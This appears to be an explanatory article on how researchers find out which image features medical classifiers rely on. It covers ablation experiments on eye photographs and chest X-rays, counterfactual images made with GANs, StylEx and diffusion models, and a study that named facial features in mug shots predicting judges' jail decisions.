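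The stripe contains the macula and the optic disc, while the central circle contains only the macula. Mitani and colleagues concluded that fine features around the disc are crucial. This is plausible, but none of the four masks covered the disc alone. The same pattern would appear if the macula and the disc carried the same signal, because masking only the macula would then reduce the model's performance slightly, while masking both would reduce it a lot.

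The team also used ablation to test whether the classifier simply measures how pale the retina is, since anemia can make tissue pale. Blurring a photograph barely changes its overall colour, so it should have little effect on the accuracy of a classifier that relies only on paleness. A blur with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, on images 587 pixels wide, reduced the AUC for moderate anemia from 0.92 to 0.83, so overall paleness can't be the whole signal. But 0.83 is still far above guessing, and paleness could account for much of the remaining performance.

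Mitani and colleagues also suggest testing these explanations by how quickly the classifier's predictions respond to a change in the patient's hemoglobin. If the classifier measures paleness, its predictions should respond within minutes or hours. If it relies on small vessels that change slowly, they should lag by weeks or months.

In *Detecting hidden signs of diabetes in external eye photographs*, Babenko, Mitani and colleagues (2020) predicted diabetic eye disease and poor blood sugar control from photographs of the front of the eye, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.79 in their largest test group. Masks of different shapes are hard to compare when they hide different amounts of the image, so the team trained some networks on a central circle and others on the outer rim, with the same number of visible pixels. The centre was more informative for every prediction. Its advantage was largest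 for cataract, a clouding of the lens behind the pupil, which the team had included as a check because its location was already known.

The centre of such a photograph contains the pupil, the iris, and the white of the eye with its blood vessels, so the comparison mostly shows that the eyelids are not the main source of the signal. Shrinking the photographs to 75 pixels across lowered the AUC only slightly, and it dropped substantially only below 35 pixels. The finest vessels would be hard to make out at 75 pixels, so the signal probably does not depend mainly on their shape.

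Diabetes affects the size of the pupil, so the team measured it directly. Adding pupil size to a model based on patient records such as age and sex generally raised the AUC by about 0.01 at most, although two predictions in one test group improved by 0.03 to 0.04. The classifier that used the photographs still did better in every case, so pupil size can't explain most of its advantage. Covering the pupil could not have isolated the effect of its size, because that would also have removed its colour and the light reflected from the retina.

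### Race from X-rays

With chest X-rays, removing parts of the image failed to locate the signal. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They describe race as a social category, and radiologists can't read it from an X-ray. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99, and 0.89 to 0.98 at other hospitals. The journal version is *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

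The team divided each X-ray into nine squares and retrained the network with one square blacked out. The AUC for telling White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91, whichever square was missing. When they trained the network on one square alone, the AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for those in the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for those in the bottom row. Most squares carry enough of the signal to make up for the loss of any other.

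Removing detail didn't isolate the signal either. Networks trained on X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels still did better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.66. When the team filtered out the large shapes and kept only the fine texture, the networks remained accurate even when the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. After the team dimmed the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the networks still had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for Black patients in two datasets.

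Other tests used the original network without retraining it. Covering the lungs lowered the AUCs from 0.93 or 0.94 to between 0.85 and 0.87, and showing only the lungs lowered them to between 0.68 and 0.74. But an X-ray with the lungs blacked out still shows their outline, so the network could have used their shape.

Blurring the X-rays had a much larger effect. The preprint gives two sets of AUCs for this test, none above 0.72. Networks retrained on smoothed X-rays stayed accurate until the blurring was obvious to the eye. The amount of blur may have differed between the two tests, but the contrast fits the finding of Hooker and colleagues that when a network isn't retrained, much of its drop in accuracy can come from the altered images being unfamiliar to it.

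The tests with squares make a single local cause, such as a marker that technicians placed in one corner, very unlikely. They can't exclude something that affects the whole picture, such as the exposure, because every square would contain it. Banerjee and colleagues argue against this explanation because the networks worked at other hospitals, and because in two of the datasets all patients had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same process. Body mass index and recorded diagnoses were also poor predictors of race, with AUCs of at most 0.61. But the team could not name any feature that the networks used, so a developer who wanted to keep a model from using race would not know which part of the X-ray to remove.

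The same explanation may not hold for other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of race from heart ultrasound were less accurate and did not carry over well between institutions. Its experiments suggest that those predictions relied on known confounders.

### Eye disease as a natural ablation

Disease can act as a natural ablation by destroying the normal appearance of one part of the retina. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a classifier for sex on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank and tested it on 252 from an eye hospital. It was right for 85.4% of the healthy eyes (123 of 144) and 69.4% of the eyes with disease at the fovea (75 of 108). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and Korot and colleagues take it as a sign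 that the fovea matters for the prediction.

The two groups of eyes probably differed in other ways. Patients with foveal disease tend to be older, and older people more often have cloudy lenses, which blur the photograph. Someone who can't see well with the fovea may have trouble looking steadily at the camera's target. Poor image quality can cause this kind of drop without damage to the fovea. On UK Biobank photographs that specialists considered too poor to grade, the classifier's accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 86.5% on the others. The team excluded such photographs from the hospital group, but those that remained could have varied in quality.

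The disease also sometimes extended beyond the fovea. The team counted any lesion that reached into the area around it, so an eye with bleeding across the whole retina would qualify. Because UK Biobank volunteers are mostly healthy, a badly diseased retina is unlike most of the images this classifier was trained on, as is a photograph with a black patch. A different mix of men and women is a less likely explanation, since foveal disease was about equally common in both.

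Eyes with equally severe disease away from the fovea would make a better comparison than healthy eyes. Patients with foveal disease in only one eye would also be useful, because age and sex are the same for both eyes. Researchers could also cover the fovea in photographs of healthy eyes and retrain the classifier to test whether the rest of the retina is enough to predict sex.

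## How are counterfactual images made, and what do they show?

Covering the optic disc hides its size, colour and vessels all at once, so ablation can't show which of these a classifier uses. A counterfactual image keeps the disc and changes its appearance. Software alters a photograph of one eye until the classifier's prediction changes, for example from "female" to "male", while keeping the image as close to the original as possible. A researcher can then compare the two pictures. If the only visible difference is wider vessels, vessel width is a good candidate for what the classifier responds to.

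A researcher can try to make such an image by following the gradient, which means brightening or darkening each pixel in whichever direction moves the score towards "male". Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* that, with an ordinary classifier, this tends to produce adversarial examples, in which changes too faint for a person to see flip the prediction. Most methods therefore add a generator, a network trained on many real photographs to produce realistic images of eyes. Medical researchers have mainly used image translation, style-based generators such as StylEx, and diffusion models.

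### Image translation

Many generators are trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two networks are trained against each other until the generated images are hard to distinguish from real ones. In image translation, the generator turns a photograph from one group, such as eyes without macular edema, into one that could pass as coming from the other group.

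Nobody has photographs of the same eye with and without the swelling at the same moment, so the generator can't learn from matched pairs. CycleGAN, a widely used design, instead trains two generators, one to add the swelling and one to remove it. They are trained so that a healthy photograph converted to swollen and back closely matches the original. This discourages them from replacing one eye with another, because the converted photograph would then no longer match.

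In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that detect diabetic macular edema in fundus photographs. Varadarajan and colleagues' classifier had given far fewer false alarms on this task than retina specialists. Narayanaswamy and colleagues aimed to generate hypotheses "without human priors", so that nobody has to guess in advance what to measure.

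Hard exudates are the most obvious candidate. If translated photographs gained exudates near the fovea, that would suggest the classifier uses them. But the specialists could see exudates too. To explain why the classifier did better, the images would have to show some other sign, or a better way of using exudates, such as counting them or measuring their distance from the fovea.

A translated image also shows every change at once, and the most striking or familiar change can distract viewers from the others. If exudates appear and the macula becomes slightly darker, for example, most viewers will notice only the exudates. Lang and Cole-Lewis give this as a reason for adjusting attributes separately.

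It also matters whether the classifier is used to make the images. A generator trained only on two sets of images learns how the sets differ, including differences that the classifier ignores. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) presents a method designed to compare two sets of medical images without a classifier. It edits an image in a quarter of a second. Such a method can help researchers study a dataset, but its images are not evidence of what any particular classifier uses.

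### How StylEx finds attributes

StylEx, the method Lang and Cole-Lewis used, includes the classifier in the generator's training. It builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates each image from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Ideally, changing one coordinate changes only one aspect of the image.

The team first trains the classifier, C. An encoder, E, then turns a photograph X into a short list of numbers. StylEx adds the classifier's output for X to this list, calculates the style coordinates from it, and passes them to the generator, G, which redraws the photograph. The redrawn picture is G(E(X)). During training, the software adjusts the encoder and the generator to reduce three errors together:

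total = L_adv + 0.1 × L_rec + 0.1 × L_cls

L_adv is the usual GAN error, which is large when the discriminator can tell that the picture is generated. L_rec, the reconstruction loss, measures how much the copy differs from the original:

L_rec = |X − G(E(X))| + LPIPS(X, G(E(X)))

The first part compares the pixels. LPIPS compares the two images in the inner layers of a trained network, which matches human impressions of similarity better than pixel differences do. L_cls, the classifier loss, measures how much the classifier's output changes between the original and the copy:

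L_cls = KL(C(X), C(G(E(X))))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two outputs are identical. If the classifier gives the original photograph a score of 0.8 for "male" and the copy 0.79, the loss is about 0.0003. If it gives the copy 0.5, the loss is 0.19.

Without the classifier loss, the generator could omit a faint sign with little increase in its other losses. A slight paleness along the eyelid covers few pixels, so a copy without it would still look realistic and similar to the original. But if the classifier relies on the paleness, omitting it changes the classifier's score, so the classifier loss pushes the generator to reproduce it.

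The generator, trained for eight days on four specialised chips, had 5,952 style coordinates. The team discarded the first 2,048 because they tended to make coarse, often unrealistic changes. They tested the rest one at a time on 1,000 images, 500 from each class. For each image, they raised and lowered the coordinate by four standard deviations, redrew the image and ran the classifier on the result. An image counted if its classifier score moved by more than 0.15.

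To pass the filter, a coordinate had to move the score this much in more than X% of the images in both classes, or more than 2X% in one class. The effect also had to be consistent. If raising a coordinate pushed photographs of women towards "male", lowering it had to push photographs of men towards "female". Coordinates that failed this check often produced pictures so unlike real photographs that the classifier's output was unreliable. The coordinates that met both requirements became the attributes that experts looked at.

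The team set X by hand for each classifier, usually near 10%, so that about ten attributes would remain. The number of attributes therefore doesn't show how many signs a classifier uses. A shift of four standard deviations is also very large. If a coordinate followed a bell curve, fewer than one photograph in 30,000 would lie that far above the average. The classifier's reaction to a change this large may be a poor guide to how much the attribute matters in ordinary photographs.

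Lang and Cole-Lewis applied StylEx to eight predictions in three kinds of image. The table gives the classifier's AUC, the number of attributes that passed the filter and the number that an expert panel discussed in detail.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Passed the filter | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Low hemoglobin | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
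| Front of the eye | High HbA1c (9% or more) | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Fundus photograph | Sex | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Fundus photograph | High systolic blood pressure | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| Fundus photograph | Smoking | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Race | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

The team wanted classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, so that there would be a clear signal to explain, but those for smoking and HbA1c fell well short. In total, 42 attributes passed the filter. One expert in each field chose the 15 that the panel discussed, preferring changes that were easy to see, looked plausible and didn't repeat one another. This was a sensible use of the panel's time, but it favours signs that doctors already know how to recognise.

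### Known signs and a possible new one

Some of the predictions served as positive controls, which test a method on cases where the answer is known. For cataract, one attribute added cloudy spokes reaching from the edge of the lens towards its centre, and another dimmed the retina's red reflection in photographs. For abnormal chest X-rays, one attribute enlarged the heart. Doctors already use these signs to recognise the conditions.

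The controls for high blood pressure and low hemoglobin are more relevant to models trained on outcomes. Their labels came from a blood pressure monitor and a blood test, so the classifiers did not learn what to look for from doctors' readings of the photographs. StylEx still produced changes that doctors already associated with these conditions, namely narrower retinal arteries for high blood pressure and less prominent vessels on the white of the eye for low hemoglobin.

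These results show that StylEx can bring out a real sign, but not how often it misses one or suggests a false one. For blood pressure, for example, the panel discussed only one of the four attributes that passed the filter. Researchers could plant artificial signs in the training photographs and measure how many StylEx recovers. Some of the other attributes, such as eyeliner and X-ray exposure, are probably not signs of disease.

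The most interesting candidate for a new sign came from the classifier for HbA1c. Making the eyelid margin paler raised the predicted chance of high blood sugar. The panel suggested that the paleness might reflect disease of the meibomian glands, which release oil along the lid's edge. Earlier studies had found this disease to be more common in people with diabetes. The panel also listed other possible explanations, including medication, irritants, hygiene and make-up.

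Lang and Cole-Lewis did not measure eyelid colour in patients, so their result supports a claim about the model but does not test the claim about the population. Everyone in this dataset already had diabetes, so the sign, if real, would distinguish people with very high blood sugar from other people with diabetes. It might be useless for finding undiagnosed diabetes in the general public. Lang and Cole-Lewis say that their findings don't justify using the sign alone for screening.

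In Babenko and colleagues' ablation experiments, the centre of such photographs was also more informative than the rim, so a paler eyelid margin probably isn't the main signal, though it could still contribute. Researchers could test whether it does by photographing new patients beside a colour card, measuring the margin's colour without knowing anyone's HbA1c, and comparing patients of the same age and sex who wear no make-up.

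### Diffusion models and the retina

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, software adds random noise to real photographs in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo each step. The trained network can then produce a new image from pure noise.

To make a counterfactual, Ilanchezian and colleagues add only half of the noise to a patient's photograph, so that a rough trace of the eye remains. At each denoising step, the diffusion model moves the picture towards a realistic retina, the classifier's gradient moves it towards the target class, and a penalty keeps it close to the original. Their main task was classifying diabetic retinopathy, which doctors can see in a photograph.

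The team's ordinary classifier gave gradients too weak to guide the process. When these were used to make a healthy photograph look diseased, the added lesions were hardly noticeable. The team therefore trained a second classifier to resist adversarial examples, because the gradients of such classifiers correspond to visible features. The second classifier was less accurate than the first (74% against 81%, averaged over the two classes). The final method used the second classifier's gradient, adjusted to stay within a certain angle of the first classifier's gradient.

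This improved the images but made them harder to interpret. Barely visible lesions could change the ordinary classifier's prediction, while the final images show clear ones. Some of what a viewer sees may therefore reflect the second classifier, although the method is meant to explain the first.

The strength of the penalty also affects the result. At 0.7, the images stayed close to the originals, but 27% of attempts to turn a diseased eye into a healthy one failed to change the classification. At 0.3, only 6% failed. At 0.2, the lesions disappeared from most photographs, but the software also redrew many of the vessels. The team chose 0.5, partly by looking at the images. The "smallest change" that flips a prediction therefore depends on how the researchers balance realism, success and closeness to the original.

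Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then tried to spot the generated fundus photographs. In each trial, they saw two real photographs and one counterfactual for up to 20 seconds. They picked out the counterfactual 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An older method alters the photograph without using a generator. Ophthalmologists spotted its images 90.4% of the time, partly because it added waves around lesions or covered them with artificial-looking vessels.

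In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs for retinopathy. They graded 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones correctly, where the correct grade for a generated photograph was the class the software had aimed for. This suggests that the added lesions looked like disease to doctors. But the team had chosen generated images that more than five people in the first test had mistaken for real, so the result applies to the most convincing ones. On the other hand, none of the generated images showed severe disease, which should have made them harder to grade than the real ones.

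The method worked less well on cross-sections of the retina from optical coherence tomography. Ophthalmologists spotted the generated healthy scans 66.7% of the time. When the software turned a badly swollen retina into a healthy one, it filled the cavities with normal-looking tissue but often left the thickness wrong. The classifier still rated these scans as healthy with high confidence, so it evidently did not need a normal thickness to do so, which a more realistic counterfactual might not have revealed. Ilanchezian and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to rely on texture, because most of its training scans showed advanced disease.

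An expert can judge whether a generated photograph shows retinopathy, but not whether it shows a man's retina or a woman's. For an outcome-trained model, ophthalmologists can therefore judge whether the counterfactuals look realistic, but not whether they show the intended change. A separate classifier, trained on photographs from other hospitals, could partly fill this gap. If its prediction also changed for the counterfactual, the change would be less likely to be a quirk of the first classifier.

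### Counterfactual tissue

Tissue slides are too large for a generator to produce whole, so software cuts each slide into many small tiles. The label, such as a gene mutation, usually applies to the whole slide, and nobody knows which tiles contain evidence of it. Multiple instance learning trains a model to combine information from the tiles into one prediction for the slide.

MoPaDi uses a diffusion autoencoder, which summarises a tile as a list of numbers and can redraw the tile from that list. It moves the numbers towards the target class and then draws the altered tile. A pathologist can then compare the cells in the two tiles and describe what has changed. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* argues for diffusion models over GANs because they train more stably, give better images and preserve details unrelated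 to the change.

Changing a few tiles may not change the prediction for a whole slide. *SCALE* (2026) describes a method that spreads the change across larger regions. It finds the tissue pattern most strongly associated with the target label, such as infection with human papillomavirus, and a diffusion model draws that pattern into the image. The software then runs the finished image through the model that made the original prediction and records how much the score has changed. This check is needed because a generator can change its internal numbers without changing the image in the intended way.

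*CPathOGen* (2026) likewise uses a generator to test pathology models that were not used to build it. A researcher can therefore run several models on the same altered tissue image and see which models' outputs change.

Counterfactual images can also be made without drawing new tissue. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024) introduced HIPPO, which makes counterfactual slides by adding or removing regions of tissue. HIPPO identified the regions responsible for missed mutations in the gene IDH more reliably than attention, the weights that a model gives to different tiles. It can show that a patch of tissue matters, but not whether the model responds to the shape, colour or spacing of its nuclei.

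### What a generator can add, merge or leave out

A generator learns which features tend to occur together, so it may change two of them even if the classifier uses only one. Suppose a classifier for smoking relies on vessel width, and smokers in the training photographs also tend to have paler discs. The generator might make the vessels wider and the disc paler. The smoking score would rise, and an expert could reasonably conclude that both changes matter, although the classifier ignores the disc.

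Ilanchezian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which earlier researchers used a StyleGAN to make counterfactuals for a macular edema classifier. Signs of the disease began to appear in the images before the classifier changed its decision. This shows that a realistic picture of disease can contain more or less than the classifier needs to change its decision. It doesn't prove that the generator added signs the classifier ignores, because the classifier's score can rise before it crosses the threshold.

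StylEx reduces the problem by changing one coordinate at a time, but a coordinate may not correspond to a single property of the eye. GANs often mix features of the patient with the type of camera, the lighting or the quality of the image. If one coordinate both widens the vessels and sharpens the picture, the classifier may be responding to the sharpness. To check this, a researcher could widen the vessels in real photographs with ordinary editing software, keep the sharpness the same and run the classifier again.

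Omissions are harder to notice. Ilanchezian and colleagues had few photographs of advanced retinopathy, and when they asked for severe disease, the software usually added only a few scattered bleeds. It did not draw laser scars or large hemorrhages. The classifier gave the intended class a probability below 0.25, which revealed the failure. But when a counterfactual flips the prediction using one sign, viewers can't tell from the picture whether the classifier also uses another sign that the generator can't draw.

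Lang and Cole-Lewis report that some of their animations clearly showed a subtle change that the experts could neither describe nor explain. Such an attribute is still evidence about the classifier, since changing it changes the score. But people can't measure it consistently in new patients until someone has defined it. Lang and Cole-Lewis also warn that StylEx needs a lot of data and computing power, and that it may work less well on images without a standard layout, such as photographs of skin.

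### One black box explaining another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that these methods use one black box to explain another. A viewer can't easily tell whether a change in the picture reflects the classifier, the generator's tendency to produce typical images or a fault in the search.

The classifier can be run on a counterfactual image however the image was made, and the new score shows how the classifier responds to it. The generator's influence matters when someone compares the image with the original and decides which difference changed the score. The generator may also keep some signs from appearing at all. Researchers could test for this influence by repeating the whole procedure with a classifier trained on shuffled labels. Attributes that appeared again would probably come from the generator or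 the dataset.

Kelly and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use a generator. For each image that the classifier rates as diseased, a program called ReX covers different combinations of regions, usually with black, and searches for a small set of pixels that is enough on its own to produce the same classification. In the stricter version, which they call a complete explanation, removing those pixels must also change the classification.

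To alter a scan that the classifier rates as healthy, the method picks the most similar diseased scan and looks up its explanation. It places a small rectangle at the corresponding position in the healthy scan and moves the pixel values inside it, step by step, towards values from the explanation. If the prediction doesn't change, the method tries larger steps and then a larger rectangle. A user can also choose the location, for example to test whether changing one part of the brain would be enough to change the prediction.

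The team tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and compared it with MoPaDi and GANterfactual, which uses image translation. With complete explanations, 85% of the altered brain scans changed the prediction while staying within 0.25 of the original on LPIPS. For the skin images, 67% did so within a looser limit of 0.48. The generators changed more predictions on the skin images when the limit was looser still, but often by altering much of the picture. Some of MoPaDi's images showed a completely different lesion or brain.

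The GAN's images were also much more alike than the originals, as if it had learned one pattern and applied it to every patient. This supports the complaint about generators, although Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier might have contributed by relying on a simple shortcut. The comparison also put the generators at a disadvantage, because the team trained both with default settings, the brain scans came from only 110 patients, and MoPaDi's developers had designed it for tissue slides.

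A counterfactual image's closeness to the original is a doubtful measure of how well it explains a prediction, since an adversarial example is closer than any visibly altered image and a doctor can learn nothing from it. Kelly and colleagues say they aim to audit classifiers, so even a medically meaningless change is useful to them if it changes the classifier's diagnosis. Someone looking for a new sign of disease, however, needs a change that could occur in a patient.

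ReX covers parts of the image with black, so its explanations may partly reflect the classifier's response to unfamiliar images, the problem that Hooker and colleagues measured. The software then keeps only a sorted list of the pixel values in an explanation and discards their arrangement. It can brighten a patch of brain until the classifier predicts a tumour, but it has no direct way to widen a vessel or draw the spokes of a cataract. A generator is probably still better for signs such as narrowed arteries, where shape matters more than brightness. Kelly and colleagues have yet to test whether clinicians find their images useful.

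## Who decides what a change in an image means?

A counterfactual image shows a change in pixels, which someone has to describe in words before anyone can look for it in new patients. The paler eyelid edge that Lang and Cole-Lewis found could be described as a pale lid margin, blocked oil glands or a trace of make-up, and each description requires a different test: measuring the colour of the lid, examining the glands, or asking patients to wash their faces first. Perhaps only one of these is associated with high blood sugar, although all three fit the image.

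The most detailed procedure for finding and testing such names comes from economics and uses images of faces instead of organs. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan studied what in a defendant's face predicts whether an American judge will jail the defendant before trial.

### A model of judges' decisions

Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected records of 51,751 arrests from one county in North Carolina, each with a mug shot and the judge's decision. They trained a convolutional network on 22,696 of the mug shots to predict which defendants the judge would send to jail to wait for trial.

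On 9,604 other cases, the network's AUC was 0.625. A model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and sex reached 0.780. The face is a weak predictor by the standards of medical imaging, but the quarter of defendants with the highest network scores went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The jail rates of people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

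Ludwig and Mullainathan's model was trained on human decisions rather than outcomes. A medical equivalent would be a model that predicts which patients a doctor will admit to hospital. They stress that their claims are about how judges behave, not how defendants do. Training on decisions makes it easier to name what the network picked up. A judge saw each defendant, so the signal is probably something a person can notice, even if judges couldn't describe it. In contrast, nobody has ever reacted to a patient's sex in a retinal image, so there is less reason to expect people to recognise the sign when they see it.

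To test whether the network was only picking up features psychologists already knew about, the team recorded each defendant's sex, age and race and asked online workers to rate the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Together, these features accounted for about 22% of the variation in the network's predictions, most of it due to sex. The remaining variation could be noise or something nobody had yet named.

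### What people saw in the morphed faces

Ludwig and Mullainathan first tried an attribution map on a network that predicts age, which they chose because everyone knows what age looks like. The map highlighted almost the whole face, so they could not use it to name a specific feature.

They then trained a GAN on the mug shots and used it to "morph" faces. The software starts with a generated face and changes it step by step to raise the predicted chance of jail, while the GAN keeps the result looking like a real mug shot. In one pair of pictures of the same man, the predicted chance is 13% in one and 41% in the other.

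The age network also served as a positive control. The team showed participants pairs of faces morphed by age, without telling them what differed, and asked which face had more of the hidden feature. After ten practice pairs with feedback, participants chose the older face 97.8% of the time. When asked to describe the difference, they mentioned age or hair colour in 81.5% of their answers.

For the jail predictor, 54 online workers each looked at 50 morphed pairs and guessed which face was more likely to go to jail. They received a small bonus for each correct answer and learned after every pair whether they had been right. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time.

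When other workers looked at pairs of real mug shots, they guessed the judge's choice correctly only 51.4% of the time. Real faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with jail, and morphing removes most of these differences. But the two tasks also had different correct answers. Workers who saw real photographs had to predict an actual judge's decision, which is hard even for the network, while those who saw morphs only had to predict the network's output. So the improvement from 51.4% to 67% overstates how much morphing by itself helps people see the signal.

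At the end, the workers described what had differed between the faces. Three research assistants who didn't know the study's findings sorted the answers into categories they created, and an answer counted only if at least two of them put it in the same category. Nearly 40% of the workers named something related to grooming.

Ludwig and Mullainathan deliberately left the interpretation of the morphs to other people. They compare the morphs to Rorschach ink blots, where viewers' own ideas shape what they see. If the researchers had looked at the faces and thought of grooming, nobody could have told whether the idea came from the network or from them. When many strangers independently write down the same thing, it is more likely to come from the pictures.

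A few striking pairs could also have produced this agreement, since all the workers saw pairs from the same set of 100. To check, the team took workers who named grooming and looked at others who had seen mostly different pairs. Of these others, 31% also named grooming, compared with 35% of all workers, so the agreement doesn't seem to depend on particular pairs.

Choosing the word "well-groomed" still involved some judgement. The most common words in the answers included "shaved", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy", which suggests that many workers were looking at facial hair. "Has a beard" would have been narrower and easier to measure, but of little use for describing women. Testing it might also have given a different result from testing grooming.

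### Finding a second feature

To find out what else the network responded to, Ludwig and Mullainathan repeated the procedure with grooming held constant. For every jailed defendant in the training data, they looked for a released defendant with the same grooming score, then trained a new network on these matched pairs. Grooming no longer helped predict who went to jail, so the new network was unlikely to learn to use it. They also matched the pairs on skin tone because it was correlated with grooming.

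Fifty-two workers saw the new morphs. This time, about 22% of the comments described how heavy or full the face was, with words such as "wider", "rounded" and "jaw". Defendants with heavier faces were *less* likely to go to jail.

Medical researchers could use the same method. For macular edema, a team could match swollen and healthy eyes on their hard exudates, train a new classifier on the matched eyes and see what changes in its counterfactuals. But each added feature makes close matches harder to find, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not settle how many rounds are possible. Some medical datasets would probably run out of matches after one or two rounds.

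### Measuring the names on real photographs

The morphs are artificial, so the next step was to check the names on real mug shots. A separate group of 343 workers scored nearly 33,000 photographs for grooming on a nine-point scale, and raters did the same for heavy-facedness. The table gives the share of variation (adjusted R²) that each set of features explains, first in the network's predictions and then in the judges' decisions.

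| Features | Network's predictions | Judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Both | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Sex, age, race, skin tone and four features from psychology | 22.0% | 1.6% |
| All of the above, plus people's guesses about the judge | 27.3% | 2.2% |

The two new features therefore explain only a small part of the network's predictions, and nearly three quarters of the variation in those predictions is still unexplained. The percentages for the judges are tiny because their decisions are hard to predict from a face. Even the network's own prediction accounts for only 3.3%. The differences in jail rates are easier to interpret. The rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best and worst groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the heaviest and thinnest faces.

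The raters did not agree well about grooming. The scores that two workers gave the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. Averaging helps, because random disagreements partly cancel out. If r is the correlation between two single ratings, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With about 10.8 ratings per photograph, this comes to 0.64, which is usable but not good. If the errors are random, a perfect measurement of grooming would account for about 3.9% of the variation in the predictions instead of 2.5%. A medical sign on which two doctors agreed this poorly would have little use in a clinic, where usually only one doctor examines each patient.

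The correlation with the predictions also leaves open whether the network responds to grooming itself or to something that goes with it, such as a tired expression. Researchers could check by morphing faces to change only the grooming and asking raters to confirm that nothing else changed.

The link with the judges' decisions is more robust for heavy-facedness than for grooming. Each additional point on the nine-point heavy-facedness scale was associated with a jail rate 2.3 percentage points lower, and accounting for all the other measured features hardly changed this. The same adjustment reduced the difference for grooming from 2.0 to 1.0 percentage points, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Heavy-facedness also helped to predict the judges' decisions after accounting for the network's prediction. A named feature can therefore capture something that the model missed, and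 it needs its own test in the population.

Both researchers had worked with the same 9,604 cases for a long time, so they might have tuned their analysis to those cases without noticing. To guard against this, they had set aside another 19,009 cases and didn't use them until the journal had accepted the article. The main findings were similar in these cases.

Finally, they tested whether appearance can affect this kind of decision. They asked online workers to act as judges and choose which of two defendants to jail, and randomly assigned each defendant's charge, criminal record and facial morphing. The workers jailed the less groomed and thinner-faced defendants more often. Real judges might behave differently, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle the question. But naming the features allowed them to design an experiment, because nobody can randomly assign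 an unidentified signal in a courtroom.

### An expert panel instead of a crowd

An online worker can recognise a scruffy beard but wouldn't know what a healthy retina looks like. Lang and Cole-Lewis therefore had an ophthalmologist examine the photographs of eyes and a cardiothoracic radiologist examine the chest X-rays. The specialist suggested what had visibly changed, and a panel that also included engineers and social scientists then discussed why the change might help the classifier. Written prompts helped the panel consider disease as well as how people use the equipment, who is in the dataset and how patients live.

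The mix of people was useful because a panel of eye doctors alone might have missed the link between eyeliner and low hemoglobin. But the panel aimed for consensus, and agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because one confident member can persuade the rest. There was also only one specialist for each kind of image, so there is no way to know whether another would have chosen the same name.

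Experts may also overlook things that they don't expect. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 people who worked for a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to jail. None mentioned the defendant's appearance, apart from race. After looking at pairs of real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses about the judges' decisions were about as accurate as the network's, but the two seemed to draw on different information, since combining them roughly doubled the share of variation explained.

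For retinal photographs, researchers could combine the two approaches. Perhaps 20 ophthalmologists, working separately, could study the counterfactual pairs with feedback until they could predict which photograph in each pair the classifier would score higher. Each would then write down which features they had looked for, and a different group would measure those features in real photographs. If the ophthalmologists could not learn to make these predictions at all, any name they gave the change would be a guess.

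An engineer and a radiologist could agree on the name for a change in an image and still imagine opposite changes. One of the names from Lang and Cole-Lewis's panel is "underexposure", which their abstract reports was associated with predictions that a chest X-ray was abnormal. An underexposed photograph is too dark, but an underexposed X-ray film is too pale, because the parts of a traditional film that receive the most radiation turn black.

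The name "underexposure" also includes a cause, too little radiation reaching the detector. But a pale X-ray can also come from a large patient, whose body absorbs more radiation, or from the software that adjusts the brightness of digital images. A more careful name would describe only what is visible, for instance "the average brightness of the area over the lungs is higher". Another hospital could measure that in an afternoon, then check the machine's settings to see whether exposure was the reason.

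### A signal in knee X-rays that nobody has named

Some signals are hard to put into words. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network on knee X-rays, labeling each image with the patient's reported pain instead of a radiologist's grade. The network predicted pain better than clinicians could. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this a discovery without a hypothesis, and take it to mean that some knees have physical defects that medicine doesn't yet understand. But Pierson's team could not identify the defects.

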